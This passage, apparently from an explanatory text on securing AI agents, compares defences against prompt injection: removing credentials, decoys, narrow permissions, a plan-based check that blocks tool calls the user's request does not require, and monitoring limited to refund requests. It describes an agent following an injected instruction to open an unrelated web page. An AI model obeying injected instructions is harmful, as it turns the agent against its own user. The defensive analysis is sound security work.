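Removing the key accounted for all of the protection. The decoy saved no additional records, but it let the defender identify the attacker, which is useful for keeping the same attacker out of other systems. With 20 attempts per version, the true success rate against either protected service could still be as high as 16%, and a more capable attacker might have found another way in.

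Narrow permissions work the same way as removing the key. An agent that can't send email outside the company can't leak files by email, whether or not anyone notices the injection. Such a limit has no false alarm rate in the usual sense, although it stops some legitimate work. Since breaking one link stops the attack, as argued earlier, the limit only needs to block one step the attacker can't do without.

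*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a more flexible limit. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate process works out from the user's request which tool calls the agent should need and where their inputs should come from. The system then compares the agent's actual calls with this plan. In a booking example, the agent follows an injected instruction to open an unrelated web page. The system blocks the call because nothing in the request requires it, and it can do this without detecting any earlier stage of the attack.

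This design protects an honest user from a malicious document. It does not help when the user is the attacker. In the case of the fictional travel agent Varda, the fraudulent customer's own request would authorise the booking, so the company needs a payment check on the server. The design also does not cover cases where the attacker has corrupted the source the user wanted the agent to rely on.

Monitoring is most useful for decisions that no fixed rule can make, such as whether to refund a customer for a fault that nobody can verify. A company could run its detector only on refund requests, where fraud is much more common than in conversations overall. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, and the detector caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of the honest ones, about 27% of flagged requests would be fraudulent. Staff could reasonably check the flagged requests by hand before issuing any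 refunds for them.
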